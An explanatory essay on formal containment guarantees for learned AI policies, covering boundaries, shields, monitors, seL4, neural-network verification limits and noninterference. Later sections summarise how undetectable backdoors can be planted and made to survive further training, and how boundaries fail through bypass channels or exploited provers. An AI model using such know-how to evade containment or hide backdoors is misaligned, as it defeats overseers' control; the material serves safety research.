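# Containment guarantees that hold for every policy a learner could acquire, compared with verified fixed programs

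## Two kinds of safety guarantee: one program, or every policy

AI containment, also called AI boxing or AI confinement, is the practice of putting barriers around an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only in limited and known ways. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats it as a tool for testing and developing systems that nobody yet has reason to trust, not as a long-term solution to AI safety. A containment guarantee is a claim that the barriers work, and the strongest support for it is a mathematical proof.

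Since the 1960s, computer scientists have proved that particular programs do what their developers intended, and they have since verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4. These proofs start from the program's text, which exists before the program runs. A trained system offers no comparable starting point, because its developers find out what it does largely by running it, and further training may change its behaviour. A barrier around such a system therefore has to work for every behaviour that training could produce. This is a different mathematical claim from one about a single program, and it has drawbacks.

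### A computer in a closed room

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a simple set-up. A human operator sits at a computer in a room with one door. At each step, the computer displays a string of text of limited length, and the operator types back a string of text and a reward between 0 and 1. The room is designed to keep all information inside as long as the door is shut.

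The computer's observations are the messages the operator types, and its actions are the messages it prints. A **policy** is the rule by which the computer chooses its next action from what it has observed so far. Cohen and colleagues write this as $\pi: \mathcal{H}^* \rightsquigarrow \mathcal{A}$, where $\mathcal{H}^*$ is the set of all possible records of the conversation up to now and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of messages the computer could print. The wavy arrow means that the rule may give probabilities over messages instead of a single message. A policy is deterministic if the same record always leads to the same message, and memoryless if the choice depends only on the latest observation.

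In **training**, an algorithm sets the policy by adjusting the numbers inside the system in response to data or reward. Any adjustment can change what appears on the screen. A **learner** is a system whose policy comes from training and may keep changing as training continues. An ordinary program also has a policy, but only the one its author wrote.

The **boundary** is everything between the learner and the outside world, including the walls, the door, the operating system and the code that puts text on the screen. A **channel** is any route by which events inside can affect what people observe outside, or the reverse. The screen and keyboard are channels by design, and heat, noise and the power cable may be unintended ones. A **specification** is a written requirement exact enough to prove things about, such as "the computer's only output is text on the screen, at most 100 characters per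 message". The **trusted base** is the set of parts and assumptions that must be right for a guarantee to hold. If the proof covers the code that drives the screen but assumes that the processor executes this code correctly, the processor is part of the trusted base.

### The two claims side by side

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare argued that all the properties of a program can in principle be deduced from its text. His example is a routine that divides $x$ by $y$ by repeated subtraction. The remainder $r$ starts at $x$ and the quotient $q$ at 0. While $y$ is no larger than $r$, the routine subtracts $y$ from $r$ and adds 1 to $q$. For 17 divided by 5, the remainder goes 17, 12, 7, 2 and the quotient goes 0, 1, 2, 3. The proof works because each pass through the loop leaves $r + y \times q$ unchanged, so it still equals $x$ when the loop stops, and the loop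 stops only when $r$ is smaller than $y$. Hoare's formal proof takes twelve lines and covers every pair of non-negative integers, which testing examples could never do.

The corresponding claim for a learner has an extra part:

| | Fixed program | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| In symbols | $P \models \varphi$ | $\forall \pi \in \Pi: \; B[\pi] \models \varphi$ |
| In words | $P$ satisfies the property | For every policy $\pi$ in the class, the boundary with $\pi$ inside satisfies the property |
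| What the proof examines | The text of $P$ | The boundary $B$ |

$P$ is one program with a known text, and $\varphi$ (phi) is the property that the specification requires. The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", $\forall$ means "for every", and $\in$ means "in". For the learner, $\pi$ is a single policy and $\Pi$ is the class of policies under consideration, ideally every policy the hardware could run. $B$ is the boundary, and $B[\pi]$ is the complete system with policy $\pi$ running inside it. A claim that $B[\pi] \models \varphi$ for every $\pi \in \Pi$ is a policy-independent guarantee.

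Hoare's theorem covers all inputs to one program. The claim about a learner should also cover all inputs, but for every policy in $\Pi$ that might process them. If $\Pi$ contains only one policy, the two columns of the table are much the same. The engineer has to fix the boundary $B$ first, and the guarantee must then hold for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$, because a boundary tailored to last month's policy may be worthless after another month of training.

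Computer security has long used this form of claim. *Robust Hyperproperty Preservation for Secure Compilation (Extended Abstract)* (2017) defines a partial program as "robustly" satisfying a requirement if the program still satisfies it when linked with any other code, including hostile code. In the closed room, the boundary corresponds to the partial program and the learner corresponds to the other code.

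### Counting policies

A much smaller machine than the one in the room shows how large the extra range is. Take a device that receives one of 10 possible observation values and answers with one of 4 actions. A deterministic memoryless policy for this device is just a table with ten rows and one action in each row. There are four ways to fill each row, so there are

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

such tables. (The general count is $m^n$ for $m$ actions and $n$ states, as Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, note. The ten observation values play the part of the states here.)

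Suppose the fourth action is the dangerous one. A table avoids it only if all ten rows contain one of the other three actions, which is true of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ tables, or slightly under 6% of them. If a tester feeds the device all ten observation values and never sees the fourth action, this proves that the table the device held during the test avoids it. The test provides no evidence about the other 1,048,575 tables, and a training update that changes a single row replaces the tested table with one of these. If the tester tries only nine of the ten values, four tables fit the results, and one of them contains the dangerous action.

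An engineer could instead block action 4 with a small circuit on the device's output, which passes actions 1, 2 and 3 unchanged and replaces action 4 with action 1. To verify the circuit, the engineer checks four cases, one for each action that could arrive, and finds that action 4 never comes out. This check doesn't depend on the table inside the device, so the result holds for all 1,048,576 tables.

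It also holds for a great many policies that the count leaves out. A policy with memory can respond differently to the same observation depending on what came before. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gives the number of deterministic policies with full memory over $h$ steps as

$$|\mathcal{A}|^{\frac{(|\mathcal{A}|\cdot|\mathcal{O}|)^h - 1}{|\mathcal{A}|\cdot|\mathcal{O}| - 1}}$$

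where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $|\mathcal{O}|$ the number of observations. (On this convention the first action comes before any observation.) For the device, two steps already allow $4^{41}$ policies, about $4.8 \times 10^{24}$. Three steps allow $4^{1641}$, a number with 988 digits. Policies that pick actions at random form a continuum, so there are infinitely many of them. The engineer still has four cases to check, because whatever produces the next action, it is one of the four. The same goes for a learner whose policy changes halfway through a run.

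The stop is a small example of what researchers on reinforcement learning (training by reward) call a shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the policy's latest choice, and returns the choice the system will carry out. The definition does not include the policy itself. The paper calls a shield strongly safe if every policy becomes safe once its choices pass through the shield. This is the learner's claim from the table above, relative to a model of the environment, so a proof of it depends on that model being right.

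### Moving the proof to the container

The engineer still needs a proof, but about a different component, and Hoare's division routine is a fairly good example. Suppose a learner in the closed room takes over dividing $x$ by $y$, and nobody knows how it arrives at its answers. The engineer can put a checker between the learner and the screen. The checker reads $x$ and $y$ directly from the keyboard, because if it took them from the learner, some policy could substitute an easier question. It accepts a quotient $q$ and remainder $r$ only if both are non-negative integers, $r$ is smaller than $y$, and $r + y \times q$ equals $x$. Otherwise the screen stays blank. Proving the checker correct is, if anything, easier than proving the division routine correct, because the checker has no loop. The proof establishes that every answer on the screen is right, whatever policy the learner acquires.

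The proof cannot establish that an answer will ever appear. Hoare's theorem has a similar gap, since it describes the result only if the program finishes. A separate argument shows that the division routine does finish: when $y$ is at least 1, the remainder shrinks on every pass, so the loop must end. No such argument works for the learner, because the class $\Pi$ includes a policy that prints 7 in reply to everything. A policy-independent guarantee can cover only what the boundary can enforce by itself. Answers to division problems are unusually easy to check, since a few lines of arithmetic suffice. No comparably simple checker exists for medical advice. The boundary can still limit the length of the advice, but the proof cannot establish whether the advice is any good.

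Engineers in other fields have long accepted this trade. A pressure relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever caused the pressure to rise. Memory protection in a processor prevents a program from accessing another program's memory, whatever code that program runs. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) draw both parallels for AI agents and prove a theorem of the same type for the software that turns an agent's outputs into actions on real systems.

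Barriers that look solid but have no proof behind them have a poor record. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and looked at the major sandboxing and virtualization products (software meant to isolate other software). Every one they looked at had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. Moon and Varshney cite a more recent case, a Linux kernel flaw named Copy Fail that went undiscovered for almost a decade.

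A rule that blocks dangerous actions one at a time also doesn't necessarily keep the total danger down. Heck and colleagues examine a popular design that blocks an action if its risk of disaster exceeds that of the safest option available at that moment by more than a set factor. In their example, the acceptable risk is 10%, and the design permits one action at the start and another later. A policy that takes both has a risk above 10%, although each action passed its check. Someone who had only seen the design block bad actions, and seen policies that take only one of the two actions, would have had no reason for alarm.

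A proof is vulnerable to errors in its trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct. Hoare noted that a proved program deserves great reliance only if the compiler (which translates it for the machine) and the hardware are also correct. Moon and Varshney, who verify a boundary around a learner, can leave the AI model, its training and its strategy out of their trusted base, but they must assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the software they verified. In the closed room, this means assuming that the computer can affect the world only through the screen. The four-case check of the stop needs a similar assumption, because a second wire that bypassed the circuit would make the device unsafe even if the check was correct.

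Anyone building or judging a boundary needs to know exactly what the builder promises, which policies the promise covers, how it is enforced, and what it assumes. The statement "the computer in the room cannot reach the internet" specifies only the promise. It may be true of every policy, or only of those that ran during testing. The means of enforcement could be a firewall or a missing cable. A firewall is a program that needs its own proof, and removing the cable works only if the machine contains no working radio. Even if the statement is true for every policy, the promise may be too narrow for the purpose. Babcock and colleagues point out that disconnecting a machine does not protect the tests people run on it, the systems that monitor it, or the hardware itself from tampering.

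## Why a learned policy cannot be checked in advance as a fixed program can

The standard example of a verified fixed program is the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the kernel's C code follows its specification in every possible situation. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for a complete, general-purpose kernel. They had a written program to work from and were free to rewrite it, whereas the developers of a trained network usually have neither advantage when they need the guarantee.

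### What the seL4 proof took

The seL4 kernel consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Its proof is 200,000 lines long, and a proof-checking program called Isabelle confirmed every step. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took about 20, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and 9 on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

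Klein and colleagues worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one states what each request to the kernel should achieve. A more detailed one, which they generated from a prototype, contains the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code. They proved that every step the C code can take matches a step in the detailed description, and that every step there matches one in the abstract description. The kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no malformed request from a program can subvert it. Most of the labour went into the more than 150 invariants the kernel needed, which are statements that stay true throughout, such as the statement that $r + y \times q$ is constant in Hoare's division routine.

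The verification also exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had exposed before it began in earnest. While proving that the two higher descriptions matched, the team made about 500 changes to them. About half related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. The team had designed the kernel from the start to be provable, for example by keeping interrupts switched off most of the time.

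Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were all correct. Later work removed some of these assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues add a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct. They also prove that the kernel enforces its access controls. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* lists further extensions to system initialisation and to Intel processors. The proofs still assume that the hardware is correct.

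That list includes no assumptions about the programs that run on top of the kernel. In the 2009 proof, a user program may change any memory it has access to, in any way and at any moment, so the result covers benign, buggy and malicious programs alike. A learner could be one of those programs. The seL4 theorem is a proof about the kernel's fixed code, but its guarantee holds for every policy running above the kernel.

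### Policies that do not exist yet, or keep changing

An engineer who wants to prove something about the learner itself has no policy to examine in time, because the containment boundary has to be ready before training begins.

The training program is itself a fixed text written before the run, so an engineer could try to verify it instead of the policy. But its inputs include the training data and a stream of random numbers. A theorem about the training program that holds for all inputs has to cover every policy that any data could produce, which is the claim $\forall \pi \in \Pi$ again. If the engineer fixes the data and the random numbers too, the final policy is fully determined, but in general the only practical way to find it is to run the training. Some restrictions can still be proved beforehand. For example, a network with only three outputs can never choose a fourth action, whatever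 it learns, because the engineer has built that small boundary into the network.

This obstacle is one of principle, but it lasts only until training stops. The network's weights are then fixed and software can read them, so a proof about them becomes possible.

Further training changes the network, and a proof about one version can't cover later versions, however good the verification tools become. The engineer could verify the network again after every update, if verification were fast enough, or freeze it and give up further learning.

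Even with its parameters frozen, a system that keeps notes may act differently in its second week because its notes have grown. Formally it still has a single policy, but the proof has to cover every set of notes it could accumulate.

### Network size

In practice, whether a frozen network can be checked depends on whether any tool can handle it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual competition where researchers compare their tools. Each problem consists of a network, a range of permitted inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The tool must either prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or produce an input that breaks it.

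Many of the tools push a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculate bounds on the output. A toy network shows why this is hard. Let one unit compute $a = x + 1$, let another compute $b = x$, and let the output be $a - b$, which is always 1. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $a$ lies between 1 and 2 and $b$ between 0 and 1. A tool that doesn't track the fact that $a$ and $b$ depend on the same $x$ can establish only that the output lies between 0 and 2. Cutting the input range in half and treating each half separately halves the uncertainty. But with ten pieces for each input, a network with 5 inputs needs 100,000 separate calculations, and one with 30 inputs needs $10^{30}$. The leading tools track many such dependencies and choose their cuts carefully, so they do far better than this, but they still face the same growth in the number of calculations.

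The networks in the competition vary enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve (safety certificates for controllers) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Two inequalities hold for every state in a bounded space |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class |
| ViT (image classification with small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 leaves the class unchanged |
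| VGGNet16 (image classification) | 138 million | about 150,000 | Changes to selected pixels, from one to all of them, leave the class unchanged |

A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about fifty times the size of VGGNet16. The gap is wider than this ratio, because the VGGNet16 problems cover only slight changes to particular photographs. The only benchmark in the table that covers a whole space of situations uses networks with at most 4,000 parameters. The ViT entries are transformers, like today's language models, but they are deliberately shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small classifier that takes this list as input.

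The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 55 came from a tool whose developer describes its positive verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

A network of fixed size performs a finite calculation, so a complete tool would eventually answer every one of these questions, but this could take a very long time for a large network. One benchmark translates logic puzzles into networks, so that a network has a bad input exactly when its puzzle has a solution. Every known method for solving such puzzles takes exponential time in the worst case, so faster computers alone probably won't be enough. Training networks to be easy to verify might help more, and one of the benchmarks compares methods for doing this.

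### Nobody can write the specification

A proof also needs a precise specification of the property to be proved. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, so the specification would need a detailed world model. A weaker requirement, that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, would need a reliable way to identify a network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary use but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

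None of this has much to do with learning. A programmer who wrote a medical adviser by hand would have the same trouble, and even the seL4 team had a version of it. Klein and colleagues concede the cynic's point that their proof may show only that the code has the same bugs as its specification. (Their specification is a third of the length of the code in the same notation, so people can at least read it.)

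I don't think more computing power would remove this obstacle, because it doesn't provide a definition of harm. No theorem rules out such a definition.

The difficulty is conceptual, and it also limits what anyone can promise about a boundary. But a boundary's engineer can choose a property that is easy to write down, such as a limit of 100 characters per message. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a similar approach for whole systems. For example, engineers can define what it means for a self-driving car to avoid collisions even though they can't define correct object recognition.

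### Undecidability

Some researchers see a deeper barrier in the theory of computation. In the 1930s, Turing and Church showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop (the halting problem). Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it answers 7 to every question. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

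Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this reasoning to AI (a journal version followed in 2021). They model a superintelligent machine as a program $R$ that takes the state of the world $D$ as its input and acts on the world. In their definition, the machine is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that $R(D)$ will harm humans, and lets it run otherwise. They then argue by contradiction:

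1. Suppose that a procedure can always tell whether a given program will harm humans on a given input.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ and afterwards carries out an explicitly harmful routine.
3. The new program harms humans exactly when $T$ stops on $I$.
4. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The argument validly rules out a perfect predictor, but a boundary doesn't have to predict anything. Suppose the program from step 2 runs inside the closed room, and its harmful routine sends a command to a machine outside. The program reaches that routine only if $T$ stops, and the boundary then blocks the command, as it blocks every command to outside machines. This doesn't require anyone to know in advance whether $T$ will stop.

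A boundary may also block harmless actions, which Alfonseca and colleagues' definition forbids. The circuit that replaces action 4 with action 1 does so even when action 4 would have done no damage. Undecidability for all programs also doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones, as Hoare's routine and seL4 show, and the engineer can choose a boundary program simple enough to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restricted programs are useless for a superintelligence, which has to deal with problems like epidemics and poverty. That may well be true of the system inside the boundary, but it doesn't follow that a restricted program is useless as the boundary itself.

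The proof itself depends on a form of containment. Step 3 works only if running $T$ harms nobody, and the reason given is that a Turing machine, an abstract computer, is isolated from the external world.

Real computers also have finite memory. A machine with $n$ bits of memory and no outside input must stop or repeat an earlier state within $2^n$ steps, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. But for a single kilobyte of memory, $2^n$ has 2,467 digits, so this bound is no practical help.

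Undecidability matters when a boundary must filter messages by their meaning. If the learner writes programs for the operator to run elsewhere, no filter can allow every harmless program and block every harmful one. A filter can instead require each program to come with a valid proof of safety, but it will then reject some harmless programs whose proofs nobody has found.

### What testing can miss

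Developers who can't prove that a network is safe usually test it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what such tests can establish. In the paper, a dishonest company trains a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key flip the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

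Their most general theorem applies to every training procedure, assuming that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography rests on this assumption, although nobody has proved it. If it holds, a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored classifier that no efficient test can tell apart from the honest one by submitting inputs and looking at the answers. Without the backdoor's key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

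In a second theorem, the tester also has the complete network and the training data. The theorem covers a narrower class, networks with one hidden layer trained by a method called random Fourier features. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, there is still no efficient algorithm that can tell whether such a network has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for another type of one-layer network under a different hardness assumption.

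These theorems concern a trainer who plants a backdoor on purpose, and they provide no evidence that ordinary training produces one. This hardly matters for a policy-independent guarantee, because the class $\Pi$ also contains the backdoored policies. Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but is left unchanged by gradient descent, the standard method of further training.

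The second theorem also creates a problem for verifiers. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers whose answers stay the same when the input changes slightly, but the method admitted an undetectable backdoor. An efficient verifier couldn't tell backdoored classifiers from ones without a backdoor, so if it never certified a backdoored classifier, it would have to reject nearly all the others too.

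Goldwasser and colleagues offer a partial defence that doesn't require detecting a backdoor. A wrapper runs the classifier on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. For any classifier, even a malicious one, the average barely changes when someone alters the input by much less than the amount of noise. Whether the averaged answers remain accurate depends on assumptions about the task. A trainer who knows the noise level can also design a backdoor that relies on larger alterations.

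### Freeze, verify, then release

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Because testing is so weak, they propose guaranteed safe AI, which combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that provides a proof, or at least a sound bound on the probability of failure. Developers would release a system only with such a guarantee.

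In one version, the verifier examines the frozen AI system. In another, developers replace the network, or its most important parts, with ordinary software that an AI writes and a verifier can check. The second version avoids three of the four obstacles, because the program exists before its release, doesn't change afterwards, and can be far smaller than the network that wrote it. Nobody has to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. In the closed room, a few lines of arithmetic likewise checked the quotients of an unknown learner.

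Both the specification and the model of the world are still missing. Critics doubt that anyone could model something as complex as the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that is safe according to the model is safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only about 37%. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that good enough models are possible. That seems plausible, although such a model might be part of a network that nobody can interpret.

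Other critics expect that a system allowed to act only when it has a proof would be far less useful than its competitors, even after heavy investment in verification. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers could spread the cost of specifications and methods over many systems. The critics seem right about general-purpose assistants, because nobody has a specification for them. Their objection is weaker for narrow tasks like those Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, which include translating code between programming languages and building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

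Proofs that treat a network as a mathematical function can also fail in practice, because computers round numbers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Large networks add long lists of numbers in an order that can vary between machines. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a network's specification on one type of hardware but satisfied it on another. A small program that works with whole numbers avoids most of this trouble.

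Even if the critics are wrong on every point, the proposal protects people only from the moment of release. Something unverified has to run before then:

| Stage | What is running | What a safety proof can rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A policy that changes with every update | The boundary |
| Search for a program and its proof | The AI that writes the candidates | The boundary, including the proof checker |
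| Verification | The verifier, reading a frozen text | The verifier's own correctness |
| Release | The verified policy or program | The proof about that text, and the model of the world |
| Further training | A changing policy again | The boundary |

Dalrymple and colleagues describe their framework as agnostic about containment methods, but they need one themselves. To reduce the work of verification, they suggest training an AI to write proofs while it interacts only with a theorem prover and can do nothing except add to a library of formal facts. They consider this safe because the AI has no actions that would meaningfully influence the outside world and knows little beyond mathematics and computer science. The first reason concerns the boundary, so it can hold for every policy if the theorem prover really is the only channel. The second depends on what one training run happened to produce,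 and it is rather weak, since the computer science literature contains a great deal about how to break out of software containers.

The theorem prover therefore has to withstand any text the AI could send it, including text designed to exploit a bug in the prover. Proving that it accepts only valid proofs would not be enough, because malformed input might make it do something other than accept or reject. The seL4 team faced the same requirement when they proved that no request from a user program, however malicious, could subvert the kernel.

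## Stating the claim: which properties can hold for every policy

An engineer who wants a guarantee for every policy must first state a claim that is both true and useful. Nobody can prove that "the learner can do no harm", because nobody can specify harm. It is easy to prove that the screen never shows more than a billion characters per second, but that protects no one. The engineer has to choose which policies the claim covers, what conditions it allows outside the boundary, what property it guarantees, and the highest probability of failure it allows.

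### Policies and environments

Moon and Varshney allow the policy to be any function from the history so far to an action. This is a good default. It puts no limit on memory, so it includes a policy that behaves well for a thousand steps and then changes. It also covers random policies, because once the coin flips have come out one way or another, a random policy acts exactly like some deterministic one. If no deterministic policy can break the boundary, no random policy can. The same goes for probabilities. A random policy's chance of a breach is an average over deterministic policies, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. (This assumes that the policy's coin flips are independent of any random choices the boundary makes.)

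It matters more whether the policy can react to what it observes. Suppose the door of the closed room has a lock with a random one-digit code, and the learner gets one attempt. An engineer who considers only fixed lists of actions will find that each list opens the door with probability 1/10. But if the code appears in an error log on the learner's computer, a policy that reads the log opens the door every time.

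Even without the log, the 1/10 probability depends on when the lock draws its code, because for any particular code, some policy in the class has that digit built in. The claim is true only if the lock draws the code independently of training, so that the code could not have influenced the policy.

A boundary that relies on encryption can be guaranteed only for a smaller class of policies, since a policy with unlimited computing time could try every key. The limit on the learner's computing power then becomes part of the trusted base.

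The environment is everything outside the boundary that the system interacts with, including the operator. The guarantee "No signal leaves the room while the door is shut" can hold whatever the operator types, but "Nothing the learner writes ever reaches the internet" fails if the operator memorises a paragraph and posts it online. The engineer can exclude such operators from the claim, but this adds an assumption about people that no software proof can check.

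### One boundary for all of them

With these choices made, the full claim is

$$\exists B \;\; \forall \pi \in \Pi \;\; \forall E \in \mathcal{E}: \quad \Pr\big[B[\pi] \text{ violates } \varphi \text{ in } E\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\exists$ means "there exists", $E$ is an environment, $\mathcal{E}$ is the class of environments the claim allows, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted probability of failure. When $\varphi$ must always hold, the engineer drops the probability and requires that no run violates it.

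The order of the quantifiers matters. Suppose a device has two output sockets, the engineer has one cover, and every policy uses only one socket. Then for every policy there is a boundary that contains it, namely a cover on the socket it uses. But this doesn't let the engineer guarantee containment, because the cover has to be placed before training settles which socket the learner will use, and no single placement contains both a policy that uses the left socket and one that uses the right.

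Developers sometimes offer a different probability, the chance that training yields a safe policy:

$$\Pr_{\pi \sim \text{training}}\big[\pi \text{ is safe}\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Suppose $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 1%. Under the developers' claim, one training run in a hundred may produce a policy that breaches the boundary every time it runs. If they train 100 policies independently, the chance that at least one is unsafe can be as high as $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If breaching the boundary also raises a policy's score and the developers keep the best performer, they will probably pick an unsafe one. The engineer's claim still holds after this selection, because it covers all 100 policies. But if its 1% applies to each run of the policy separately, the chance of a breach somewhere in 100 runs can also reach 63%, so the engineer has to state the period the claim covers.

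Moon and Varshney rank guarantees similarly. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs somebody tested, a distributional one covers a stated distribution of inputs, and a universal one covers every action the system could emit. They place alignment training at the distributional level, provided its assumptions hold, and ordinary sandboxes at the empirical level. That seems fair for today's sandbox products, but stronger guarantees are possible in principle, since the seL4 proof covers every program that runs on the kernel.

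### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which requirements a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program when it is about to violate them. Firewalls, security kernels and most hardware protection work this way. (Schneider's "security policy" means a requirement on a system, not a learner's policy.) The monitor doesn't have the program's text and can't predict its later steps, so it is in much the same position as a boundary around an unknown learner.

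Schneider derives three conditions from this set-up:

1. The monitor sees a single run, so each run must meet or fail the requirement by itself.
2. The program might stop at any moment. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor can't let it continue in the hope that later steps will put things right.
3. The monitor has to act after finitely many steps, so every unacceptable run must become unacceptable at some definite step.

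A requirement that meets all three conditions is a **safety property**, meaning that something bad must never happen and any violation occurs at a definite moment. One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the program has read a file. Once it has, the monitor halts the program at the first attempt to send anything. This works for every policy, but only if "send" includes every way of getting a message out, and Schneider warns that some of these may be hidden deep inside the system.

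Engineers can also combine monitors to build a complicated boundary from parts simple enough to verify. If one monitor limits the length of messages and another limits their number, running both enforces both limits.

A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. One example is the requirement that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a shared printer. A violation occurs at a definite moment, just after the tenth second, but the monitor can't prevent it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the engineer changes "ten seconds" to "ten steps of the program", the monitor can enforce the requirement, because a halted program takes no more steps, but the person at the printer may then wait forever.

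Schneider's result also assumes that the program can't tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor sees every relevant step and has enough memory. The first two assumptions belong in the trusted base of almost any boundary. Memory is rarely a problem, although enforcing a requirement that depends on the entire past can need a record that grows without limit.

### Promises that something will happen

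A **liveness property** requires that something good eventually happens. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes the good thing as always possible, no matter what has occurred so far. "The learner eventually answers" is an example. However long the screen has been blank, an answer could still appear at the next step, so a monitor can never establish a violation. Halting the learner before it answers would ensure that no answer comes.

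Every requirement that applies to runs one at a time combines a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the learner gives the right answer" combines "it never gives a wrong answer" and "it eventually gives an answer". The checker for division problems in the closed room enforces the safety property for every policy, but whether an answer eventually comes depends on the learner.

A boundary that can act on its own can do slightly more than halt. If ten minutes pass without an answer, it can print "no answer" on the screen. The reader then gets a reply on time under every policy, including one that never does any work.

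### Secrets

Suppose the operator stores a secret bit on the computer, the bit is 0, and the screen shows 0. A learner that always prints 0 and a learner that prints the secret bit would both produce this run, but only the second leaks the bit. No monitor could tell them apart by watching the run. To find the leak, someone has to know what the screen would have shown if the bit had been 1.

Goguen and Meseguer turned this comparison into a definition in 1982, which they called **noninterference**. As Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains it, one group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does can influence what the second group later sees. Formally, for every sequence of commands $\alpha$ and every command $a$ that the observer might try next,

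$$\text{test}(\alpha, a) = \text{test}(\text{purge}(\alpha), a)$$

Here $\text{test}(\alpha, a)$ is the output of $a$ after the system processes $\alpha$, and $\text{purge}(\alpha)$ is the same sequence without the commands from the secret group. For example, suppose a key holder enters a key, and a reader then asks for the system's status and gets the reply "ready". Noninterference requires the same reply when the key holder has entered nothing. If the reply is instead "no key loaded", the system has disclosed in the first run that a key exists, although nothing in that run looks wrong.

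Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this wider kind **hyperproperties**. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if each of its runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted collections of runs, and a system satisfies it if the collection of all its runs is in that set. A limit on the probability of a breach also concerns the whole collection, because the probability can't be determined from any single run.

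Blocking some of a system's runs can never break a safety property, but it can break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that, on any run, can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. Blocking the first two options leaves only runs that output the secret bit, so the system now leaks it.

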